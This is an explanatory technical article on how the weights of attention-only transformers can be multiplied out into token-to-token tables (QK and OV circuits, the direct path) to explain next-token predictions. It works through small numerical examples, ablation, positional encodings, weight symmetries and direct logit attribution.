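# How the weights of attention-only transformers explain next-token predictions

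## What an attention-only transformer computes and what explaining it means

An attention-only transformer is a language model built from attention layers alone. The transformers behind today's large language models alternate attention layers, which carry information from one word of a text to another, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each word separately. Leaving out the MLP layers makes the model weaker but its calculation much simpler. A researcher can multiply out this calculation and read from the weights, the numbers set by training, which earlier words affect a prediction and in which direction.

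Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced this approach in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021). They applied it to models with zero, one and two attention layers, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Their wider goal was mechanistic interpretability, which means recovering the algorithm that a trained network runs, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They chose small models to start from the simplest case and work upwards. They dropped the MLP layers partly because attention poses its own problems, which are easier to study in isolation, and partly because they had made little progress with MLP layers, which they called a major weakness of the work. Researchers still study small attention-only models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), for example, examines one with two layers, eight attention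 heads per layer and 3 million parameters.

### From text to loss

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The models of Elhage and colleagues have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At every position, the model predicts the next token using only the token at that position and the ones before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls this left-to-right, causal or autoregressive language modelling.

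The first step turns each token into a vector. If $t_i$ is a column of zeros with a single 1 in the row that belongs to the token at position $i$, then the embedding matrix $W_E$ gives

$$x_i^0 = W_E\, t_i ,$$

which simply picks out that token's column of $W_E$. In a typical model of the 2021 work this vector has 768 components.

Each position has a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts with the token's embedding. Every attention layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back, so after any number of layers the stream at position $i$ equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added there. No layer overwrites the stream, although a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

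After the last layer the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}} ,$$

where $\ell_c$ is the logit of candidate $c$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only differences between logits carry meaning.

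Cross-entropy loss measures how good a prediction was. For one token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. One more nat of loss on a token means the model gave the right token a probability about 2.7 times lower. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8 nats.

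Suppose the text is "the cat saw the" and only the tokens "cat", "dog" and "tree" can follow, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss at this position is 0.41 nats if the next token is "cat" and 2.41 nats if it is "tree".

### Inside an attention head

The steps so far treat each position separately, so a model with only these steps could predict only from the current token. Attention heads connect the positions. Each layer has several heads, typically twelve in the 2021 models, and each head has its own four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ map the residual stream down to a much smaller space (64 dimensions in those models), and $W_O$ maps back up. The destination token, $i$, is the token at whose position the model is computing, and a source token, $j$, is a token it attends to.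 A source token can be the destination token itself or any earlier one. The head then computes as follows.

1. It forms a query from the destination, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key from each source, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
2. It scores each pair by a dot product, $s_{ij} = q_i^{T} k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the small space.
3. A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that later tokens get no weight.
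4. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the attention pattern $A_{ij}$: positive weights that sum to one for each destination.
5. It forms a value from each source, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and averages the values with those weights, $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$.
6. It maps the average back up, $h_i = W_O r_i$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the same computation with row vectors, so its matrix products run in the opposite order. Models also need a way to represent word order. Elhage and colleagues added a position signal just before the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so position can influence where a head attends without entering the residual stream.

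In the example, suppose the scores from the final "the" to the four tokens "the", "cat", "saw" and "the" are 1, 3, 0 and 1. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.10, 0.76, 0.04 and 0.10. The head's output at the last position therefore comes mostly from the value of "cat".

The usual description of an attention layer obscures how separate the heads are. It stacks the averaged values $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. But cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives

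$$\left[\,W_O^{1}\;\; W_O^{2}\;\cdots\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots ,$$

which is just the sum of the outputs that the heads would produce on their own. Heads in the same layer share an input and never receive each other's output. A head in a later layer does receive what earlier heads have added, since it takes its input from the same stream.

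The logits are $W_U$ times the sum of the original embedding and the head outputs, so each of these contributes its own amount to each logit. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) shows this geometrically for a very small model of digits and plus signs. Adding the attention output to a digit's embedding shifts it into a region of the output space where every token has some probability and "+" has the most.

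### What removing the MLP layers costs and what it buys

MLP layers make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each one multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix before adding the result back. Much interpretability research treats these layers as where a model stores facts.

*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing the MLP layers. Removing them from a 20-layer model cut it from 87 million parameters to 24 million and raised the loss by 0.47 nats. With equal training compute, the standard model's loss was 0.26 nats lower. With equal parameter counts, comparing 20 attention-only layers with four standard blocks, the gap shrank to about 0.006 nats in two of three pairs of runs. In the third pair,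 the standard model became unstable late in training and finished with the higher loss. The remaining gap was on tokens that the preceding text did little to help predict. On a science quiz that supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model was right 74% of the time and its standard counterpart 66%.

These small models come from a company preprint and were trained mostly on synthetic text rich in reasoning. A matched pair trained on educational web text showed a wider gap, 0.04 nats. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2-style models. MLP layers sped up training, but larger attention-only models reached comparable results on tasks they weren't specifically trained on. An attention-only transformer is thus a working language model, but at a given depth it is clearly worse than one with MLP layers, and it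 is weakest where the answer has to come from memory.

The gain is in what one can do with the algebra. Imagine running a model on a text, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of freshly computed ones. Queries, keys and the attention softmax drop out of the second run. For a one-layer model, all that is left before the unembedding is

$$x_i^1 = x_i^0 + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j^0 ,$$

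where $h$ runs over the heads. The $A^h_{ij}$ are now fixed numbers and the matrices were fixed already, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Each source token adds its own amount to each logit, independently of the others, and the amounts sum exactly to the total. The same holds for deeper models once every pattern in every layer is fixed. An MLP layer would break the argument, because the output of a nonlinear curve for a sum of inputs is in general not the sum of its outputs for each.

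This linearity holds only when the attention patterns are fixed, and they change with the text, since the scores multiply queries by keys and the softmax makes the sources share a fixed total of attention. The softmax is the only nonlinear function left in the architecture, apart from any normalisation. Most real models normalise by rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of this step into the neighbouring weights, but the scaling factor varies with the text, so an exact linear account has to hold it fixed along with the patterns.

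A text of one token is a convenient check on all this. The token can attend only to itself, with weight 1. Ndubuaku and colleagues prove that the whole network, however deep, then reduces to a linear map, apart from one scaling number per layer.

The frozen-pattern argument also divides a head's computation into two parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head attends (its QK circuit), while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine how attending there affects the logits (its OV circuit). This analysis extends only partly to ordinary transformers. Elhage and colleagues expected the same methods to work on some circuits in those models, namely ones consisting mainly of attention heads. But many heads interact with MLP layers, and the team estimated that less than a third of the parameters could be analyzed this way.

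### Three questions about a prediction

"Why did the model predict this?" can mean several things, and the methods in this field answer different versions of it.

- Which earlier tokens drove this prediction? The answer concerns a single text, and consists of an amount for each token.
- What general rule do the weights hold? Here no particular text is involved. A rule might be that a certain head attends from "the" to earlier nouns and raises the logit of whichever noun it attends to.
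- Does that rule account for the model's behaviour on data? Only running the model on a good deal of text can settle this.

Researchers have long disputed whether attention patterns answer the question about tokens. Ferrando and colleagues report that the field generally regards raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations, and the steps above show why. A weight of 0.76 on "cat" determines how much of that token's value vector the head passes on, but not how large the vector is or which logits it raises or lowers after $W_O$ and $W_U$ are applied. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attended to a default token when nothing in the text matched. That token's value vector was small, so a large weight had little effect.

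A correct attribution explains one prediction, but it doesn't give a general rule. We can know that a head used "cat" to raise the logit of "cat" in one sentence without knowing whether it would do the same for "dog". A rule found in the weights may also have little effect on predictions, either because the tokens it involves almost never occur together or because another head cancels its effect.

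The basic tool for the question about data is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the model's computation and observing what changes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compare it to a knockout experiment, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. Suppose the head in the example adds 1 to the logit of "cat" and nothing to the other two. Setting its output to zero changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.67 to 0.42 and the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.86 nats, so the head reduced the loss on this token by 0.45 nats. One token is weak evidence. Olsson and colleagues evaluated each ablation on 10,000 stretches of text and ablated heads more than 50,000 times.

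The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed part. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can push the model into a state that no real text would produce. Two common alternatives are the head's average output over many texts and its output on some other text. Researchers must also decide whether to let the ablation change later heads' attention patterns. In a full ablation, later heads receive a changed input and may attend to different tokens. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a pattern-preserving ablation, which removes a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but keeps their attention patterns from the intact model.

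Even a clean ablation can mislead. Later parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a small change in loss does not prove that the missing part did nothing. The choice of measure can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between an early and a late point in a text. In small attention-only models, removing most heads other than induction heads (heads that continue repeated sequences) appeared to increase this drop. They attributed this to the damaged model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, so that context could improve its predictions on more tokens.

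Replacement can also test a specific hypothesis about a head. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces a head with a short symbolic program and measures how the model then behaves. This avoids the dispute over whether attention weights are themselves explanations, because the test is whether the program can substitute for the head.

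## Rewriting the weights as tables from tokens to tokens

Most of a transformer's weights are hard to interpret because they connect vectors whose individual components have no fixed meaning. But every calculation in an attention-only model starts and ends with tokens, which do have meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the weight matrices together until each product is a table whose rows and columns all correspond to tokens.

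### With no layers, a single table

The simplest model has no attention layers. It embeds the current token and unembeds the result straight away, so its logits are

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i .$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $W_U W_E$ is a 50,000 by 50,000 table. The column for the current token holds the logits of all candidates for the next token. Because this model has no access to earlier tokens, the best it can do is reproduce bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token in the training text. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the loss is lowest when each entry is the logarithm of the candidate's probability given the current token, plus any constant shared by the whole column. If "mind" follows "in" 7.4 times as often as "bay" does, their entries in the column for "in" should differ by $\ln 7.4$, or about 2.

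The table can only approximate these log-likelihoods. Its entries are all computed through a vector of 768 components, so its rank (the number of independent columns that can be combined to give all the others) is at most 768. Elhage and colleagues note a parallel with Levy and Goldberg's 2014 observation that many early word embeddings amount to a factorisation of a similar log-likelihood matrix.

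The product $W_U W_E$ also appears in every larger transformer as the direct path, which runs from a token's embedding to the logits without going through any head. There it doesn't have to hold all the bigram statistics, since other parts of the model predict some of them. It often seems to cover pairs that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Although $W_U$ is called the unembedding matrix, we shouldn't expect it to be the inverse of $W_E$, because an inverse would make each token predict itself instead of the next one.

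### With one layer, a sum of paths

Adding an attention layer brings in the earlier tokens. The rewriting then takes four steps.

1. Write the residual stream at the destination as the token's own embedding plus the output of each head.
2. Replace every embedding $x_j^0$ by $W_E t_j$, so that the formula starts from tokens.
3. Multiply by $W_U$, so that it ends in logits, and distribute the multiplication over the sum.
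4. Replace the embeddings in the attention scores in the same way.

The first three steps give

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\; t_j , \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h ,$$

and the fourth gives

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\; t_i^T\, W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\; t_j , \qquad W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h .$$

Each head now has two tables of the same size as the direct path. Each entry in its QK circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, is the attention score from a destination token (row) to a source token (column), before division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Each entry in its OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, is the amount that attending fully to a source token (column) would add to the logit of a candidate next token (row).

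Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one path through the model from tokens to logits. They call the entries of such products virtual weights. The model doesn't store these numbers, but they describe how strongly one part affects another through the residual stream. A virtual weight can link any two parts, such as the output of a head in one layer and the query of a head in the next. The expansion of a two-layer model contains extra paths of this kind.

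The same result has a compact form that much of the literature uses:

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ pairs an operation across positions with an operation within each position. In $A \otimes W$, the matrix $A$ mixes the vectors at different positions in the proportions given by the attention pattern, and $W$ transforms the vector at every position in the same way. If $X$ is a matrix with one column per position, applying $A \otimes W$ to it gives $W X A^T$. The two matrices multiply $X$ from opposite sides, so they can be applied in either order. Two such operations in a row combine factor by factor, so $(A \otimes W)(B \otimes V) = AB \otimes WV$. The direct path has the identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}$ as its left factor, so it moves nothing between positions and can contribute only bigram statistics.

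Expanding the model is then ordinary algebra. The embedding is $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E$, the attention layer is $\mathrm{Id} \otimes \mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$, and the unembedding is $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U$. Multiplying the three gives the sum above. The attention pattern itself is

$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}^*\!\left(t^T\, W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\; t\right),$$

where $t$ holds the whole text with one column per token, the star stands for the causal mask, and the factor $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ has moved into $W_Q$.

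The tokens enter each head's term both as the source tokens that the OV circuit multiplies and through the softmax that produces $A^h$. Freezing the attention patterns removes the second dependence, so the logits become linear in the tokens. Changing the token at position $j$ then changes the logits at position $i$ by $A^h_{ij}$ times the difference between two columns of the OV table, summed over the heads. If $j$ is the destination, the change in the direct path is added to this.

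With live patterns, a head's attention weight on a source token also depends on the other tokens. But for a given weight, the source's effect on the logits depends only on which token it is. Two destinations that attend to "keep" with the same weight receive the same contribution from it.

### A model with six tokens

For example, suppose a model has one head, no information about position, and a vocabulary of "keep", "it", "in", "at", "mind" and "bay". The text so far is "keep it in". The row for "in" in the QK table has scores of 3 for "keep", 0 for "it" and 0 for "in". Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, the attention weights are $20.1/22.1$, or 0.91, for "keep" and 0.045 each for "it" and "in".

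In the OV table, the column for "keep" has +2 in the rows for "mind" and "bay". All its other entries are zero, and so are the columns for "it" and "in". In the direct path, the column for "in" has +1 for "mind", −1 for "bay" and zero elsewhere. The logits are the sums of these contributions:

| Contribution | "mind" | "bay" | Each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "in" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
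| Head, from "keep" (0.91 × 2) | +1.82 | +1.82 | 0 |
| Head, from "it" and "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 2.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The head raises the logits of "mind" and "bay", which both complete a phrase with "keep", and the direct path makes "mind" the more likely of the two. Without the head, "mind" would have a logit of 1 and a probability of about 0.38. The two words would be equally likely without the direct path.

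If a second "keep" replaces "it" and the old attention pattern stays frozen, the logit of "mind" rises by exactly $0.045 \times 2$, to 2.91. If the model recomputes its attention, each "keep" gets a weight of 0.49, and the logit is 2.95. The frozen, linear account does not include this small difference.

### Working with tables too large to build

In a real model, one table with 50,000 rows and columns has 2.5 billion entries, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. A one-layer model with twelve heads has 25 such tables, with over 60 billion entries in total. All of these entries are computed from about 79 million weights, most of them in the embedding and the unembedding, so the entries are far from independent. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) shows that in a one-layer model, the rank of the direct path's table is at most the size of the residual stream, and the rank of each of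 a head's two tables is at most the size of the head's internal space, typically 64.

This low rank makes the full table unnecessary for most purposes. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping it as a product of two thin matrices, split at the narrowest point. For the OV circuit these are

$$P = W_U W_O \;\; (50{,}000 \times 64), \qquad V = W_V W_E \;\; (64 \times 50{,}000),$$

with 6.4 million numbers in total. A single entry of the table is the dot product of a row of $P$ with a column of $V$. To get the effect of one source token on every logit, one multiplies $P$ by that token's column of $V$.

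Some summaries of the table can be computed from a much smaller matrix. $PV$ and $VP$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and $VP$ is only 64 by 64. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that keeps its direction.) $PV$ and $VP$ also have the same trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The diagonal of the OV table holds each token's effect on its own logit, so we can get the total of these effects from the trace of $VP$ without computing any of the table's billions of entries.

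The order matters, however, for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If $P = \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}$ and $V = \begin{bmatrix}0 & 1\end{bmatrix}$, then $PV$ contains a single 1 and has norm 1, but $VP$ is zero. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly treated the two norms as equal in their software, which distorted a diagram of how strongly heads in different layers interact. They later published a corrected version. The norm of $PV$ can still be computed from small matrices, since $\|PV\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((P^T P)(V V^T)\big)$ and both factors on the right are 64 by 64.

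Multiplying out the matrices is useful only for analysis. Running the model this way would be very slow, because the low-dimensional spaces inside the heads greatly reduce the amount of computation.

### Folding in biases and normalisation

The formulas so far leave out two ingredients of most real models. One is the bias, a fixed vector that a model adds after a matrix multiplication. A bias $b_V$ on the values has a simple effect. Attention weights sum to one, so averaging the values passes $b_V$ through unchanged whatever the pattern, and the head adds the constant $W_U W_O b_V$ to the logits. Biases on the queries and keys turn the dot product into

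$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K .$$

The last two terms are the same for every source token, so they cancel in the softmax. The term with $b_Q$ does not cancel, and it raises the attention scores of some source tokens relative to others for every destination. One can also include all biases in the weights by adding a residual stream component that always equals one.

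Normalisation takes more care. Layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the components of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation. It multiplies $x$ by $M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones and $d$ is the number of components. For any matrix $W$ that comes next,

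$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, W\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\, M\, x + W\beta .$$

A researcher can thus replace $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,M$, treat $W\beta$ as a bias, and keep only the division by $\sigma(x)$ as a separate step. Some newer models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando et al.).

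The remaining scale causes no problem at the input of the first layer if the stream there holds only token embeddings. Each token then has a fixed $\sigma$, so one can normalise every column of $W_E$ in advance for use in the head tables. Elhage and colleagues did this for their one-layer models. The direct path bypasses that first normalisation, so its table still uses the original columns.

The scale before the unembedding depends on everything the heads have added, so it varies with the text. It divides all contributions at one position by the same number, which preserves their proportions but changes the probabilities. If the scale in the six-token example were 2 instead of 1, the logits of "mind" and "bay" would be 1.41 and 0.41, and the probability of "mind" would drop from 0.73 to 0.43, but the order of the candidates would stay the same. In deeper models, paths through different layers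 are also divided by different scales, so their sizes are hard to compare.

Batch normalisation would avoid the difficulty because it uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance after training, so it folds into the weights completely. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested training future models with it, although transformers normally use layer normalisation.

### Adding position

The six-token model gives the same logits for "it keep in" as for "keep it in", because the last token attends to the same tokens with the same scores. A useful language model has to distinguish the two. How much this complicates the tables depends on where the model adds position information.

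The original method adds a vector $p_i$ for each position to the token embedding, so the stream starts as $W_E t_i + p_i$. The numerator of the attention score then has four parts:

$$t_i^T W_E^T W_{QK} W_E t_j \;+\; t_i^T W_E^T W_{QK}\, p_j \;+\; p_i^T W_{QK} W_E t_j \;+\; p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j .$$

The first is the QK circuit from before. The others make the attention score depend on the query's token and the key's position, on the query's position and the key's token, and on the two positions. The logits also gain the terms $W_U p_i$ on the direct path and $W_U W_{OV} p_j$ through each head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis of the weights of such models on the token-to-token tables. These tables contain none of the extra terms, so any effect of position has to be examined separately.

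Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the extra terms in 151 small models with one layer and one head, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They first added the average position vector to the token embeddings, so that the position terms held only deviations from the average. These terms averaged about 0.3 in the scores, while raising a source number by one raised its score by about 1.2. Setting the position terms in the scores to zero left the accuracy at 99.9%, probably because the largest of four numbers is the same in any order. Order matters in ordinary text, so the result doesn't justify dropping the position terms from a language model.

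In the models of Elhage and colleagues, where position enters only the queries and keys, the scores still have four parts, but the OV circuit and the direct path stay free of position. The position vectors in these models were sinusoidal, made of pairs of sines and cosines at various frequencies. With such vectors a head can select a relative position, such as "one token back", with a single fixed matrix. Take one pair, $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$. Moving forward by one token is the same as rotating this pair by the angle $\omega$. If $W_{QK}$ contains that rotation, $R$, the positional part of the score is

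$$p_i^T R\, p_j = p_i^T p_{j+1} = \cos\big(\omega (i - j - 1)\big),$$

which is greatest when $j = i - 1$. With $\omega = 1$, the previous token gets a score of 1, while the current token and the token two back each get 0.54. Larger weights make the preference sharper. A single frequency isn't enough, though, because the cosine repeats: the token seven back would score 0.96. Adding pairs with other frequencies raises the score at the intended distance and lowers it at most others. The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues each had a few heads that depended mainly on position, including one that attended to either the current token or the one before it.

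Many recent models use rotary embeddings instead, which rotate the queries and keys themselves. As García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, write it, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,(W_Q x_i)^T R_{j-i}\, (W_K x_j),$$

where $R_{j-i}$ splits the head's internal space into planes and rotates each by an angle proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The planes turn at different speeds. A single QK table no longer describes the head: there is one table for every distance, $W_E^T W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K W_E$, so a model with a context of 2,048 tokens has 2,048 per head. A bias on the keys no longer cancels either, because its effect on the score now depends on the distance. But the OV circuit is still one fixed table, and the path expansion holds as before.

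García-Castellanos and colleagues rotated the values as well, which gives the OV circuit a separate table for each distance. In a GPT-2-style model with MLP layers and 354 million parameters, this change lowered the loss by about 0.008 nats at the training length and gave a much larger advantage at greater lengths. Position-free OV tables make a head easier to read, and in this comparison they made predictions only slightly worse up to the training length.

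### What the weights leave undetermined

Different weights can compute exactly the same function. Whatever differs between them depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so it is risky to base an explanation on it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function, several of which affect how to interpret an attention-only model.

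The residual stream has no preferred axes. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream ($W_E$ and each $W_O$) by any rotation $R$ from the left, and every matrix that reads from it ($W_U$ and each $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$) by $R^T$ from the right. All the vectors in the stream change, but every table stays the same because $R^T R$ is the identity in each product. So it makes little sense to ask what the 200th component of the stream represents. Normalisation restricts the choice of rotation somewhat. *ARO* (2026) notes that any rotation is compatible with RMSNorm as long as the whole network shares it. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that with layer normalisation, the rotation must also leave the vector of all ones in place, because subtracting the mean singles out that direction. In both cases, the learned scales $\gamma$ must first be folded into the neighbouring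 weights.

Inside a head, the split between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ is arbitrary too. For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, replacing $W_Q$ by $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-T} W_K$ leaves $W_Q^T W_K$ unchanged. Likewise, replacing $W_V$ by $\Lambda W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O \Lambda^{-1}$ leaves $W_O W_V$ unchanged. Rotary embeddings restrict the choice of $\Lambda$ for $W_Q$ and $W_K$, because they put a rotation that depends on distance between the two matrices. *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds that rotations must then act separately within each plane, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that one can still scale $W_Q$ up and $W_K$ down by the same factor. The choice of $\Lambda$ for $W_V$ and $W_O$ doesn't depend on the position method.

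This affects common measurements. Scaling $W_Q$ up and $W_K$ down changes their gradients in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size may change even though the model behaves the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give another example, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. The method could discard different tokens for two versions of the same model. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose angles are facts about that model, but they argue that such facts concern the weights and how they came about. The angles should be shown to be stable across several training runs before anyone generalises from them. The token tables avoid this problem because they contain only the products of the weight matrices.

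Even in the tables, each row of QK scores is fixed only up to a constant of its own. Adding a constant to all of a destination token's scores doesn't change its attention pattern, because of the softmax. For example, scores of 8, 5 and 5 would give "in" the same attention weights as 3, 0 and 0. We can compare two source tokens' scores for the same destination, but a score of 3 in the row for "in" doesn't mean stronger attention than a score of 2 in the row for "at". Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put different rows on a common scale.

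Adding a constant to all logits likewise leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any column of the OV tables or the direct path can be shifted by a constant without affecting the predictions. In the six-token example, a head that adds 2 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" gives the same probabilities as one that subtracts 2 from the logits of the other four tokens. Researchers can choose the constant by convention, for instance by subtracting each column's average. The column for "keep" then has +1.33 for "mind" and "bay" and −0.67 for the rest. The difference of 2 between the two groups is the same under any convention.

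## Attributing one prediction to earlier tokens

If we hold the attention patterns fixed, each logit of a one-layer model is a sum with one term for every head and source token, plus the direct path. Listing these terms shows how much each earlier token added to a particular prediction.

### Logit contributions

A source token's logit contribution is the amount it adds, through one head, to the logit of one candidate. It equals the attention weight times the entry in the head's OV table:

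$$C^h_j(c) = A^h_{ij}\,\left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)_{c,\,j} ,$$

where the subscripts pick out the row of candidate $c$ and the column of the token at position $j$. Summing over heads gives the token's total. Adding the direct path's entry for the current token to all the contributions gives the whole logit.

In the six-token example with the text "keep it in", "keep" contributes 1.82 to the logit of "mind", and "in" contributes the remaining 1 through the direct path. In a model with several heads, it helps to look at each head separately before summing, because large effects can nearly cancel. If one head adds 2 for a token and another subtracts 1.9, the total is only 0.1.

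In the sum, the current token, "in", gets credit only for the direct path, but its row in the QK table also gives "keep" its weight of 0.91. If that row had held three equal scores, "keep" would have contributed only 0.67.

The usual name for this method is direct logit attribution. Ferrando and colleagues give a version for heads in any layer, which uses the residual stream $x_j$ in place of the embedding:

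$$C^h_j(c) = A^h_{ij}\; w_c^T\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j ,$$

where $w_c^T$ is the row of $W_U$ for candidate $c$. In a later layer, this amount belongs to a position and not to the token there, because earlier heads may have brought information to that position from other tokens. To assign it to tokens, one has to expand $x_j$ into its own embedding and the contributions of earlier heads, again with frozen patterns.

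### One logit or the difference between two

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a contribution to a single logit can be misleading. A head that added 1.82 to all six logits would have a contribution of 1.82 to "mind" and no effect on the prediction. The alternative is to choose a second candidate and explain the difference between the two logits. A token's contribution to the difference is its contribution to the first logit minus its contribution to the second:

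| Contribution | "mind" | "mind" minus "bay" | "mind" minus "at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep", through the head | 1.82 | 0 | 1.82 |
| "it", through the head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "in", through the direct path | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2.82 | 2 | 2.82 |

So "keep" helps explain why the model preferred "mind" to "at", but the direct path alone explains why it preferred "mind" to "bay".

Score differences are especially useful with a real vocabulary. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, many candidates compete for probability, and each candidate's score mixes several influences, such as grammar and meaning. Comparing two nouns cancels much of grammar's effect on both scores. But a comparison can cancel the effect someone is looking for. A researcher who compared "mind" only with "bay" would conclude that "keep" was irrelevant.

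If there is no natural token to compare against, one can subtract the average of all the logits. "Keep" then contributes 1.21 to "mind", and "in" still contributes 1. With any of these choices, the contributions add up exactly. Probabilities can't be split up this way, because the effect of an extra 1.82 on a probability depends on all the other logits.

### Reading attention patterns

Logit contributions depend on the candidate token, so researchers look at a head's attention pattern to see where it takes information from in general. The pattern is usually drawn as a grid with one row per destination and one column per source. The raw pattern shows only the attention weights. A value-weighted pattern multiplies each weight by the norm (length) of the vector that the head takes from the source, so it shows how large a vector arrives from each position.

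There are two versions of the value-weighted pattern. Elhage and colleagues used the norm of the value vector, $A_{ij}\|v_j\|$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used the norm after the output matrix, $A_{ij}\|W_O v_j\|$. The second version is safer because the arbitrary split between $W_V$ and $W_O$ affects the norm of $v_j$ but not that of $W_O v_j$. Neither norm measures direction, so a long vector may have no effect on the difference between two particular candidates.

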